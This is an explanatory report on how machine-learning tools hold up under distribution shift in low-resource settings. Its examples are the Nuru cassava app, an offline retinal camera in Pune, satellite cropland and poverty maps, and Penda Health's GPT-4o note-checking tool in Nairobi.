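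Results from other studies are more mixed. In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022), 8-bit rounding changed one digit-recognition model's accuracy by 0.04 points on normal images and 0.78 points on artificially fogged ones, but rounding did not always reduce accuracy. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that heavy pruning made networks more sensitive to shifted images. *Models Out of Line* (2022) notes that some pruned networks were more robust than the originals, depending on the architecture and the pruning method.

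There is less evidence on crop diseases. *TinyCNN* (Ho-Lam and Nguyen, 2026) compared a network of 193,000 parameters with a MobileNet of 2.3 million. They scored 98.9% and 99.8% on laboratory leaf photographs, but only 13.1% and 28.6% on 252 field photographs. The MobileNet's higher field score may not be due to its size, because it was pretrained on a large general image collection and the small network was not. A third network, also pretrained and with about five times as many parameters as the MobileNet, scored only 27.0% in the field.

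In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) tested the exact file that a phone would run, which is good practice. Rounding left the model's macro F1 score almost unchanged (96.27 before, 96.23 after) on images from the same sources as the training set. They state that this result does not establish how the model would perform on new farms, with new cameras or on a physical phone.

8-bit rounding seems fairly safe, but pruning heavily or starting with a much smaller network can cause losses that barely show up in an ordinary test. The field tests of Nuru did not include a larger network, so it is unclear how much of Nuru's error comes from the size of its network.

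### The first field test

Ramcharan and colleagues tested their model on 120 diseased leaves in a Tanzanian field. For each of the three conditions, an expert chose 20 leaves with mild symptoms and 20 with pronounced symptoms. The training photographs showed only the clearest symptoms, and the team had taken them with a digital camera instead of a phone.

| Test | PPV | Sensitivity | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
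| Held-out photographs, pronounced symptoms | 94% | 68% | 0.79 |
| Field photographs, pronounced symptoms | 92% | 39% | 0.54 |
| Field photographs, mild symptoms | 75% | 17% | 0.26 |

Most of the decline came from missed leaflets. The app displayed a result only if the model was at least 85% confident, so a lower threshold might have caught some of them but also raised more false alarms. The PPV is a poor guide to how often the app would raise a false alarm in practice, because every leaf in the test was diseased.

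The conditions were better than most farmers could manage. The researchers wiped the leaves, held the phone parallel to them and used an umbrella for shade on sunny days. The large drop for mild symptoms is therefore more likely to be due to what the model had learned than to careless photography. The app would also be most useful early on, when farmers can still remove infected plants before the disease spreads.

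### Nuru against officers and farmers

Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, compared the app with researchers, extension officers and farmers. They showed the participants 170 photographs of single leaves from a Tanzanian farm, and pointed phones running Nuru at the same photographs on a laptop screen. Ten cassava experts had agreed on the correct answers.

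The 2020 version of Nuru classified 65% of the photographs correctly. The abstract gives ranges of 40–58% for extension officers and 18–31% for farmers. The results section gives lower averages of 49% for trained officers, 32% for untrained officers, 23% for trained farmers and 12% for untrained farmers. Nuru did better than all of these groups on either set of figures, but much worse than researchers trained in cassava diseases, who averaged 86%.

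The app's 2018 version averaged 40%, with scores from 30% to 54% on four phones. The 2020 version scored between 62% and 68% on five phones. Most of the phones in the second test were different models, but the team tested the Tecno Camon CM both times, and its score doubled from 34% to 68%. The improvement therefore came largely from the app, and the newer version was also less affected by the choice of phone.

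The researchers also tested Nuru in the field on 15 plants with each condition and 5 healthy plants. They checked six leaves per plant, three from the top and three from the bottom. On single leaves, the app was right 59% of the time for mosaic disease, 56% for green mite damage, 21% for brown streak disease and 90% for healthy plants.

These figures partly understate the app's ability, because some leaves on a diseased plant look healthy. Even experts could identify brown streak disease from only 74% of the photographs of these leaves. Expert judgement is also an imperfect standard. In a separate check of 75 plants against laboratory tests, experts missed 9 of the 44 that carried a brown streak virus, so an app that always agreed with them would miss about a fifth of infected plants.

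### Six leaves instead of one

According to the abstract, checking six leaves per plant raised Nuru's accuracy to between 74% and 88%, but the results section gives 93% for mosaic disease, 73% for brown streak disease and 93% for green mite damage. The baseline for these figures is the 49% average for single leaves in the field, not the 65% above, which came from photographs on a screen. The six-leaf figures can't be compared with the officers' scores either, because the officers saw only one leaf at a time.

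Mrisho and colleagues do not explain how they combined the results from the six leaves, but the figures fit a rule that counts a plant as having a disease if the app finds that disease on at least one leaf. A majority vote could not explain the figures. If the app recognised brown streak disease on 21% of leaves independently, at least four of the six leaves would be positive on only about 2% of plants.

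If the app recognises a disease on each leaf with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of finding it on at least one of n leaves is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For mosaic disease, the formula gives 1 − 0.41⁶ = 99.5%. The table compares the formula with the results and with a stricter rule that requires two positive leaves.

| | One leaf, measured | At least one of six, calculated | Six leaves, measured | At least two of six, calculated |
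|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic disease found | 59% | 99.5% | 93% | 95% |
| Brown streak disease found | 21% | 76% | 73% | 37% |
| Green mite damage found | 56% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Healthy plant given a false diagnosis | 10% | 47% | Not reported | 11% |

With only 15 plants per condition, 93% means 14 plants, so the difference between 99.5% and 93% is a single plant. The app's results on leaves of different severity are better evidence that its errors are not independent. It recognised mosaic disease on 83% of leaves from plants with clear, moderate symptoms, 57% from plants with unclear symptoms and 37% from plants with mild symptoms. If errors were independent within each group, checking six leaves would miss almost none of the moderate cases but 6.5% of the mild ones. The average miss rate across the three groups would be 2.4%, about five times the 0.5% that the simple formula gives.

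Leaves on one plant also share a variety and a virus strain, and are photographed with the same phone in the same light. If the app can't recognise a disease in a particular variety, checking more leaves does not help, and the app will probably fail on every plant of that variety in the field. Extra leaves help most when the errors come from differences within a plant, so it makes sense to check both the top and bottom of the plant. The first upper leaf revealed none of the 15 brown streak cases, and the first lower leaf revealed a third.

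The one-leaf rule also increases false alarms. Nuru misjudged 3 of the 30 leaves on the five healthy plants. The rule would have misdiagnosed one to three of the five plants, depending on whether those leaves came from one plant or several. If the lower rate, 20%, applied in a field of 1,000 plants where 100 have mosaic disease, the app would find 93 of the infected plants and wrongly flag 180 healthy ones. A farmer who pulled out every flagged plant would lose about two healthy plants for each infected one. Checking only plants that already look unhealthy would reduce false alarms but miss more early infections.

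### Tanzania and Zambia

Green mite damage was among the problems the app identified best in 2020. In a later project, described in *Scaling of digital extension tools (PlantVillage NURU app)* (2024), Wosula, Mbilinyi and colleagues gave smartphones to 30 extension officers in Tanzania and Zambia and trained them to use Nuru. This time, both the app and the officers often misdiagnosed green mite damage, and the team proposed improving the model and training officers regularly.

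Several things had changed since the earlier field test, and any of them could have contributed. The project included a second country, where cassava varieties and growing conditions may differ, and the app's users were extension officers rather than the researchers who had evaluated it. The officers also had trouble identifying green mite damage themselves, so they may accept a wrong diagnosis from the app.

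PotatoPro quotes PlantVillage's lead engineer as saying in 2022 that cassava diagnosis had improved significantly since the 2020 study, but gives no new accuracy figure. An offline cacao app in the Philippines shows a similar gap between development and field results. *Development of a Cacao Disease Identification and Management App Using Deep Learning* (Pagaduan, Occidental and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.9% accuracy on validation images and 84.2% agreement with expert technicians in the field.

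### What working offline costs

An offline app improves only when its user connects and installs an update, whereas a company can improve a model on its server for every user at once. Going by the Tecno Camon CM results, a farmer who still had the 2018 version two years later would have got about half as many correct answers as a neighbour with the same phone and the new version. Updating can be slow or expensive on a weak connection, because even an 8-bit model is a download of several megabytes.

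Smaller updates may be possible. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues corrected a 4-bit model by adding a patch to its final layer. A 6-kilobyte patch recovered about a fifth of the accuracy the model had lost on sketches. It could not repair the rest of the network, and it would work only on phones that already had the matching model.

Errors are also harder to notice. The operator of a central server can see if one district suddenly sends many blurred photographs or reports three times as much mosaic disease. If a phone never connects, nobody sees these changes. A farmer who takes cuttings from a plant that Nuru wrongly called healthy may discover the infection only in the next crop, and may not connect it with the app. Using the app does not quickly teach people to catch its mistakes. In Kenya, trained extension officers scored 49.9% on the photograph test before using Nuru for two weeks and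 50.5% afterwards.

Finally, the developers don't receive the photographs they need most. Ramcharan and colleagues say that recognising mild disease requires training images of mild disease, some of which may need a laboratory test to confirm the label. Users photograph these leaves in the field every day, but developers can't retrain the model on images that never leave the phone. The same paper points out, however, that keeping images on the phone protects users' privacy.

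Nuru users who have an internet connection can also send photographs to experts and ask questions. IITA reports that organisations have used the app to monitor cassava diseases in 19 African countries. But the monitoring records come only from phones that connect, so the most remote farms are probably underrepresented.

### An offline eye camera in Pune

A study in India suggests that a model can run on a phone and still be accurate. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD in real-world study* (2026) describes a prospective test of Medios-AI at the National Institute of Ophthalmology in Pune. The software runs entirely on a smartphone-based retinal camera and checks for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration (AMD), which damages central vision. The study included 371 eyes of 193 adults and compared the software's results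 with two ophthalmologists' diagnoses, which were based on images from a larger camera.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three diseases | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| Glaucoma | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| AMD | 88.9% | 97.5% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 84.6% | 99.0% |

The software often detected that something was wrong without correctly naming it. With a sensitivity of 99.3%, it can have missed at most two diseased eyes altogether, so it must have labelled most of the eyes with unrecognised retinopathy as having another disease or given them its combined label of "either DR or AMD". This matters little if every flagged patient sees a specialist. Confusing a virus with mite damage is more serious for a cassava farmer, who may act on the diagnosis without seeing anyone else.

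The Pune test was also much easier than Nuru's task. All the images came from a specialised camera, while Nuru has to work with many different phones. Staff dilated the patients' pupils, and the researchers excluded ungradable images, which had caused many of the problems in Thailand. All the patients came from one specialist institution. The results are good evidence that a phone can run an accurate retinal model, but they do not show how well the system would work in a village, or whether anyone would notice if it got worse.

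Other offline retinal studies found lower sensitivity for some of the same diseases. In a 2025 paper, Senthil, Rao and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87% for early glaucoma, 90% for moderate and 96% for advanced disease. As with cassava, early cases were the hardest to detect. *AI-Powered Smartphone Fundus Camera* (2024) reported a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 88.2% for AMD advanced enough to need referral.

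### Between the phone and the cloud

A system can give immediate answers offline and still send data back later. The best design depends on how soon someone has to act, how often the device connects and whether anyone nearby can maintain equipment.

| Design | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Phone only | Remote farms or home visits with no regular connection | Old versions and unseen errors |
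| Phone, with later upload | Field workers who regularly return to a town | Corrections arrive after the decision |
| Phone, with a remote second opinion | Decisions that can wait for a few days | Confident mistakes stay on the phone |
| Local server | Clinics with several cameras and steady power | One breakdown affects every camera |
| Cloud only | Sites with a fast, reliable connection | Work slows or stops when the connection does |

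Uploading photographs later would suit many cassava projects. In the potato programme that PotatoPro describes, the leader of each farmer group receives one smartphone to use for the members. That phone could store photographs, the app's answers and the app's version number in the field, then send them when the leader next had a good connection. If the 600 leaf photographs from a 100-plant survey were 3 megabytes each, uploading them at 1 megabit per second would take four hours. At the 300 × 300 pixels that the early model used, they might be 30 kilobytes each, and the upload would take less than three minutes. Adding full-size copies of 20 randomly chosen photographs for experts to label would take another eight minutes.

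Sending only doubtful cases would use less data, but the phone has to identify them. In the first field test, the early model failed to flag most mildly diseased leaflets, so a system that forwarded only low-confidence diagnoses could miss the photographs most useful for retraining. Also sending a few random photographs of plants that the app labelled healthy would help reveal these errors.

A local server suits a busy clinic better than a farm. A computer in the building can run a larger model than a phone can, without the internet. It can also update every camera's model at once. But it needs reliable power and someone who can repair it, so a clinic with a single camera may do better with a model on the device.

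Before experts label the uploaded photographs, developers could run a larger model on them and count how often its answers differ from the phone's. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* found that compressed models tended to disagree with the originals more often on shifted data, so a rise in disagreements in one district could be an early warning of shift there. Experts could then label that district's photographs first, though they would still need to check some photographs where the models agreed, because both could be wrong.

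## Satellite and field images across countries

Satellites photograph every farm in a country, including those that no surveyor or app user has visited. Governments and aid agencies use machine learning to turn these images into maps of cropland, crop types and poverty. The maps are often much less accurate in countries that supplied no training data, and newer training methods and larger models have only partly solved this. Maps are commonly used to estimate total cropland area, and a few hundred randomly chosen ground points can correct that estimate even when the map is poor.

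### Why the places that need maps have the fewest labels

To tell whether a drought is damaging crops, an agency uses a cropland map to find the farmland in satellite images, then checks how green that land is compared with earlier years. According to Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023), in *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, errors in the map can make the agency over- or underestimate the damage. Crop type maps help forecast harvests, and poverty maps help direct aid.

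Training these systems requires labels collected on the ground, such as records of what grows in a field or what households own. The United States publishes a national crop map every year, which developers can use as labels. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) reports that in most African countries, at least four years pass between national surveys of household consumption or assets. Seven countries had never held such a survey or had gone more than a decade between surveys. Poverty maps are most useful to governments without recent surveys, but these governments also have the least data for training or checking them.

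### The WILDS benchmark

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets for measuring the effect of real distribution shifts. Every example has an input, a correct answer and a domain, such as a country or a year. The training data come from the mixture Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution in domain d and the weights q_d add up to one. The test data come from a mixture with different weights.

The benchmark has two test designs, and some datasets combine them. In an unseen-domain test, the test domains don't appear in training, and the score is usually an average. In a subgroup test, every test domain appears in training, though some may appear rarely, and the score is the model's result on the domain where it performs worst.

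Images from a new country may be harder for any model, so a low score there does not prove that the shift caused it. To separate the two, Koh and colleagues trained a second model where they could, using the same amount of data but including some from the test domains, and tested both models on the same images. The table shows the results for three datasets. Newer models have done better on the first two.

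| Task and score | Usual training data | Some test-domain data included |
|---|---|---|
| Land use, accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% | 48.6% |
| Village wealth, correlation in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Wheat heads, detection accuracy | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The land-use task is to sort satellite images into 62 categories, such as schools and shopping malls. Koh and colleagues trained networks on images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. They report 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa (averages over three training runs were 55.7% and 32.3%).

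On pre-2013 images of new places, the network was more accurate in Africa (69.1%) than in the Americas (61.4%). A buyer who had tested it only on African images from the training years would have thought Africa was one of its best regions. Oceania also had few training images, but its later accuracy was 59.1%, so a shortage of training images does not fully explain the later drop in Africa. Koh and colleagues suggest that African infrastructure may have changed more over the period.

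The wealth dataset covers 19,669 villages in 23 African countries. The network predicts an index of household assets from a satellite image that includes night-time light. The overall correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was 0.78 in countries held out of training, compared with 0.82 in the training countries. Much of the 0.78 comes from distinguishing towns from countryside. For an aid programme choosing between rural villages in a new country, the relevant correlation is the one among rural villages. It was 0.46, so the predictions accounted for only about 21% (0.46²) of the variation in wealth.

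Some of the rural error comes from inaccurate locations in the survey data. To protect privacy, the survey organisation shifts each rural village's recorded location by up to 10 km. Each image extends only 3.4 km from its centre to its edge, so some villages fall outside the images meant to show them.

In the third task, a network finds wheat heads in overhead photographs of fields, to help plant breeders compare varieties. The training photographs came from Europe and most of the test photographs from North America and Australia. Accuracy was 77.1% on new photographs from the training sites and 51.2% at the test sites, a drop of 26 points. Based on the comparison in the table, the shift accounts for about 14 of those points, so roughly half of the drop probably reflects harder photographs, for example of densely packed wheat.

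Averages hide large differences between wheat sites. Including local photographs in training raised accuracy by 1 percentage point at a Canadian site but by 31 points, from 17.9% to 48.9%, on one set of American photographs. Location, date, wheat variety and camera all varied between sites, so the effect of the camera cannot be separated from that of the country.

### Training methods meant to resist shift

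Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a network to minimise its average loss (a measure of error) over all training examples. If L_d is the average loss in domain d, this means minimising Σ q_d L_d. Koh and colleagues compared it with three alternatives:

- Group-robust training (Group DRO) minimises the largest L_d, so the worst training domain gets the most attention.
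- CORAL minimises the average loss plus λ times a penalty for differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty if the best way to predict the answer from the features differs between domains.

None of them beat ordinary training on these tasks. The wheat figures here use the full test set, so the score for ordinary training differs slightly from the one above.

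| Method | Land use, worst region | Wealth, lower of urban and rural | Wheat heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.3% | 0.45 | 51.2% |
| Group-robust training | 30.8% | 0.39 | 47.9% |
| CORAL | 31.7% | 0.44 | Not tested |
| IRM | 30.0% | 0.43 | Not tested |

Group-robust training guards against poor performance on the worst domain in the training data, but a new country may be unlike any domain in that data. In the land-use test, Koh and colleagues treated years as the domains. Using regions instead might not have helped, because Africa was one of the easiest regions before 2013, so training would probably have given it little extra weight.

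CORAL has the same weakness as adversarial alignment of leaf photographs, because the places may really differ. African images in the land-use dataset, for example, show more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) found that adversarial alignment on this dataset reduced the loss caused by changes in the features but caused a much larger loss from changes in the relation between features and answers. The network did poorly overall.

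IRM can discourage a model from relying on a misleading cue only if the cue's meaning varies between the training domains. Koh and colleagues note that metal roofs indicate wealth in Kenya and Uganda but might indicate poverty elsewhere. If metal roofs indicated wealth in every training country, IRM would not penalise reliance on them.

Koh and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ by testing on another set of domains. In the land-use and wealth tasks, they selected the smallest weight they tried for both CORAL and IRM, which is the setting closest to ordinary training.

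Group-robust training did raise accuracy for the worst-performing group in a dataset of online comments, from 56.0% to 70.0%. All the groups in that test were also in the training data. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments in training, a simpler method, reached 69.2%, so most of the gain did not require group-robust training.

### Later results on the same tasks

Better pretraining has raised the land-use scores. *Proposal2Adapter* (Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen, 2026) reports 39.4% accuracy in the worst region after standard fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images to words. It also lists 52.3% for a method called DA-MergeLoRA, about 5 points below the overall accuracy.

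DA-MergeLoRA learns a small set of changes to the network's weights for each training domain, then combines these sets based on a few unlabelled images from the new domain. This suits satellite work because a country with no surveys still has plenty of satellite images. But on wildlife photographs from another WILDS dataset, it scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning (33.6 against 35.2).

On the wealth task, the best method that Kamakshidasan and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.58 in urban or rural areas, whichever was worse, compared with 0.52 for ordinary fine-tuning. These figures cannot be compared with the earlier 0.45 because the researchers used only the visible colours and one of the benchmark's five ways of dividing the countries.

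### Eleven cropland maps in eight African countries

Kerner and colleagues checked 11 public maps that show cropland against 3,386 reference points in eight countries. At least two people labelled each point without seeing the maps, and the researchers kept only the points on which all the labellers agreed. This makes the labels reliable but probably inflates the maps' scores, as excluding disputed photographs probably did in the Aravind audit. The table gives F1 scores for cropland.

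| Country | Average | Best map | Worst map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 0.56 | GLAD (0.75) | GlobCover (0.29) |
| Malawi | 0.60 | WorldCover (0.76) | Dynamic World (0.23) |
| Mali | 0.21 | Digital Earth Africa (0.46) | Esri (0.00) |
| Rwanda | 0.71 | Digital Earth Africa (0.85) | Dynamic World (0.42) |
| Tanzania | 0.62 | Nabil composite (0.77) | Esri (0.29) |
| Togo | 0.58 | Digital Earth Africa, WorldCover (0.79) | Esri (0.20) |
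| Uganda | 0.44 | GLAD (0.57) | GlobCover (0.31) |
| Zambia | 0.58 | Esri (0.75) | GlobCover (0.20) |

The Esri map was the best in Zambia and the worst in three other countries. In Mali it missed all the reference cropland but was still 97% accurate, because only about 2% of the points there were cropland. Most of the F1 scores have standard errors of 0.15 to 0.25, so the ranking of the leading maps is uncertain, but the gap between Esri's results in Zambia and Tanzania is probably too large to be due to chance.

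In every country, all 11 maps agreed on cropland in fewer than 0.5% of pixels. Agreement can be this low even when each map finds most of the cropland. If each map independently found 70% of it, all 11 would agree on only 0.7¹¹ = 2% of it, or 0.4% of pixels in a country where a fifth of the land is cropland. The maps also define cropland differently. GFSAD includes fallow land and plantations of coffee or rubber, while WorldCover includes only annual crops.

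Maps from models trained for one region tended to do better than maps from global models. Two of the three global maps, Esri and Dynamic World, also use single images instead of a series taken through the season, so the study cannot show whether regional training or the use of an image series matters more.

### Plots, clouds, planting dates and sensors

Small plots are hard to map from satellite images. Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, studied 3,890 Indian fields with a median area of 0.147 hectares. A square field of that size is 38 metres across. The sharpest images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, so at most nine pixels fit entirely inside the field. The American Landsat satellites have 30-metre pixels, and usually none fit. Pixels that cross the field's edge mix the crop with a path, a tree or a neighbour's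 crop, and if a farmer grows two crops together, even the pixels inside the field are mixed. Sharper images only partly solve the problem. Kerner and colleagues found that maps with finer resolution tended to have higher PPV but not higher sensitivity.

Clouds hide the ground from ordinary satellite cameras, and rain-fed crops grow during the cloudy season. Suppose a satellite passes every five days and clouds cover a field on 80% of passes. The chance of no clear image in a month is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, and it is higher if cloudy days come in runs. Radar signals pass through cloud, so some mapping systems combine radar with ordinary images.

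Planting dates matter because models recognise crops partly by when they turn green and ripen. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a crop model that takes three images from different points in the season. They kept the location fixed and changed only the dates. When the dates did not match the local growing season, accuracy fell sharply but the model's confidence stayed high. Between 12% and 51% of each affected scene had confident labels that were almost all wrong, so discarding low-confidence pixels would not have removed them. However, Monte Carlo dropout, the repeated-run technique used in the cervical classifier, showed greater uncertainty in all eight comparisons.

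Satellite data varies with how organisations process it as well as with the sensor. *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (Butsko, Van Tricht and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers train some models on Sentinel-2 images corrected for the atmosphere and others on uncorrected ones. A user who supplies the wrong type creates an acquisition shift. In Goyal and colleagues' data, the typical value for blue light was 0.064 in the United States and 40.5 in India, only because the two tables used different units. Without rescaling, a model would treat Indian fields as more than 600 times as bright in blue light.

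### Pretrained satellite models in new countries

Developers now pretrain large models on unlabelled satellite archives. Some of these models turn each location into a list of numbers, called an embedding, on which a user can train a small classifier. This makes mapping quick. *National-Scale Crop Type Mapping in Morocco Using Google AlphaEarth Foundations Embeddings* (2026) describes a national map of three crop categories that took about five hours to produce. However, mapping with pretrained models still requires local labels.

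Kolluru and colleagues tested a version of NASA and IBM's Prithvi model that had been fine-tuned on about 5,000 American samples. They ran it unchanged at 37 sites in 12 countries, none of them in Africa. Average accuracy was 65% in the United States and 40% in Europe. Merging 13 classes into 10 raised accuracy by an average of 8.4 points, but mainly by making the task easier. They measured accuracy against existing crop maps, which also contain errors.

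Goyal and colleagues tested embeddings from Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth model. In American counties excluded from training, classifiers using the embeddings averaged a macro F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.37 to 0.45 for those using simple measures such as greenness through the season. When the researchers moved the classifiers between the United States and India, those using embeddings kept only 16–28% of their accuracy, while those using the simple measures kept 60–93%. Training on just 50 local fields per crop worked better than adding data from the other continent (0.64 against 0.50 in one comparison and 0.97 against 0.92 in the other).

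The test put the embeddings at a disadvantage in India. The researchers averaged them over a square of 2.56 hectares, about 17 times the area of the median field, so the averages mostly described the surrounding land. The 2021 embedding also missed the first half of the season, because AlphaEarth produces one embedding per calendar year and farmers had sown the crop in late 2020 and harvested it by April 2021.

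Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, predicted maize yields for 6,404 observations in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. With a random split, R², the share of the variation in yield that the predictions explain, ranged from 0.17 to 0.30. When Adjei held out each country in turn, R² fell to between −0.09 and −0.03, which means the errors were larger than if the overall average yield had been predicted for every field.

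The random split made the models look better than they were. Average yields differed so much between countries, from 1,256 kg per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda, that predicting each field's yield as its country's average would give an R² of about 0.27. The best model's 0.30 could therefore come almost entirely from recognising the country. Features from Prithvi did not help much in new countries, but Adjei gave Prithvi one image per season instead of the series it was designed for, so this was not a full test of it.

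Results are more encouraging for systems that use labels from many places. Butsko and colleagues adapted a small pretrained model, Presto, for WorldCereal, a global crop-mapping service funded by the European Space Agency. They report that the fine-tuned model worked significantly better than conventional supervised methods on countries and a year held out of training. In *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal*, Lisaius, Keshav and colleagues (2026) found that embeddings from another model, TESSERA, were 28% more accurate than the next best method in one test across years. That test covered only one region, so it doesn't show how TESSERA would perform in another country.

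### Correcting a cropland total with a ground sample

The simplest way to estimate a country's cropland is to add up the pixels that a map marks as crop. The result is right only if the missed cropland happens to equal the land wrongly marked as crop. PPV is the correctly marked area divided by the mapped area, and sensitivity is the correctly marked area divided by the true area, so

mapped area / true area = sensitivity / PPV.

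In Kenya, Kerner and colleagues found that the GFSAD map had a sensitivity of 95% and a PPV of 47%, so it showed 2.0 times the actual cropland area. WorldCover had a sensitivity of 34% and a PPV of 61%, so it showed 0.56 times the actual area. If a ministry switched from GFSAD to WorldCover, its cropland estimate would fall by about 70% even if the actual area hadn't changed. A map can also get the total area right by luck. In Togo, the ESA-CCI map showed 1.03 times the actual cropland area, although 38% of the land it marked as crop was something else.

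A random ground sample corrects this bias. Suppose a map of a 100,000-hectare district marks 30,000 hectares as crop. Staff visit 200 random points in the mapped cropland and 200 in the rest.

| Class on the map | Area (ha) | Points visited | Points with crops | Estimated cropland (ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 30,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 18,000 |
| Not crop | 70,000 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 3,500 |
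| Total | 100,000 | 400 | 130 | 21,500 |

The map overstated the cropland by 8,500 hectares, or 40%. Staff need to weight each class by its area, as in the table, because the raw share of points with crops (130 out of 400) would give 32,500 hectares, which is further from the truth than the map.

The standard error of the estimated share is

√(0.3² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.7² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.015,

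or 1,500 hectares, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18,600 to 24,400 hectares. Even this poor map saves work. Without it, staff would need about 750 random points for the same precision.

The 40% correction would not work in another district. If only 5% of the land there were cropland and the map had the same sensitivity (84%) and specificity (85%), it would mark about 19% of the district as crop, nearly four times the true share. The cause is low prevalence, which also lowers PPV. A formula could correct for this if the map's sensitivity and specificity were the same everywhere, but the Esri map's sensitivity ranged from 0% in Mali to 73% in Zambia. A reliable total for any area therefore requires a sample from that area.

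The points must be chosen at random, even if some are far from a road. Staff should also revisit disputed points instead of dropping them, because small or fallow plots are probably disputed most often. This need not be too expensive, since Kerner and colleagues' dataset averages only about 420 points per country.

A sample of this size corrects the total but cannot identify which pixels are wrong. Kerner and colleagues used each map to select cropland and plotted the greenness of that cropland over time. The curves differed most in Kenya, even though all 11 maps agreed on 60.6% of its pixels. An agency monitoring drought there would still need a more accurate map.

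## A language model that checks clinicians' notes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. The model learned from a vast collection of text instead of labelled cases, so nobody at Penda can list how the clinics' patients differ from the training data. Doctors who reviewed the model's advice judged most of it sound, and clinicians who used it wrote better notes. A trial with 9,691 patients found no clear benefit to their health.

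### What the tool reads and when it interrupts

Penda's clinics are open day and night and record more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of the staff who see patients are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool, AI Consult, works inside the clinics' electronic records:

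1. The clinician fills in one part of the record, such as the complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, and moves to another field.
2. The system sends GPT-4o the notes so far, without the patient's name, along with Penda's instructions for checking that part.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
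5. If the clinician changes the record, the model checks it again.

In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea. A stool test had found no parasites, so the tool gave a red alert, and the clinician removed the drug.

The tool has no numerical threshold like those of the tuberculosis products, so Penda controls how often the tool interrupts clinicians by rewording its instructions and adding examples of red, yellow and green cases. An early version gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the instructions more lenient. Penda also tried running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

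### When the connection or the model fails

GPT-4o and the clinics' records are both on remote servers, so a clinic that loses its internet connection loses access to both. If only the model service fails, clinicians can work as they did before the tool, because the checks run in the background and the tool makes no decisions. The main risk is that a clinician takes the absence of an alert as approval. The green tick reduces this risk because it appears only after a check is complete.

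Delays can make the advice useless even when the service is running. In the first month of the 2025 rollout, responses slowed sharply as more clinicians used the tool at once. Penda rewrote the software and brought the average response time below three seconds.

Red alerts also did not appear reliably on screen early that month. One patient who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing, but Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. In a test on stored notes, this advice would have counted as a success.

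### What shift means for a general model

A clinic can't measure distribution shift directly without access to GPT-4o's training data, but it can look for cases where a common answer is wrong locally.

| Local difference | Example | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Disease patterns | In Nairobi, malaria is more likely in a feverish patient who has travelled to an area where it is common | Prevalence shift |
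| National guidelines | Kenya avoids co-trimoxazole as a first choice for urinary infections because of its role in managing tuberculosis | Concept shift |
| Altitude | A blood oxygen reading of 95% is not a cause for alarm at 1,800 metres | Concept shift |
| Drugs and tests | The clinics have no CT or MRI scanner | Concept shift |
| Shorthand | "FGC" means "fair general condition" | Covariate shift |
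| Language | Many African languages have little training text | Covariate shift |

Some of these differences caused mistakes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version of the tool had read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" and flagged an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal. It also suggested tests and medicines that the clinics did not have.

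### What local instructions can correct

Each request to the model comes with instructions, called a prompt, that affect its answer without any retraining. Penda's treatment prompt lists Kenya's first-choice drugs for urinary infections and the WHO fluid doses for dehydrated children. It also includes a note that Zefcolin, which sounds like an antibiotic, is a cough syrup. Another prompt has an instruction not to mark a test as missing if only a larger hospital would normally do it.

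Adding guidance to the prompt is an easy way to correct a concept shift that someone has noticed and can describe in a few sentences. But the treatment prompt gives detailed guidance for only two conditions, dehydration and urinary infection. For others it mostly just names Kenyan and WHO guidelines, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. After using the tool, clinicians asked for Kenyan guidance on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies, and for advice that matched the drugs available locally.

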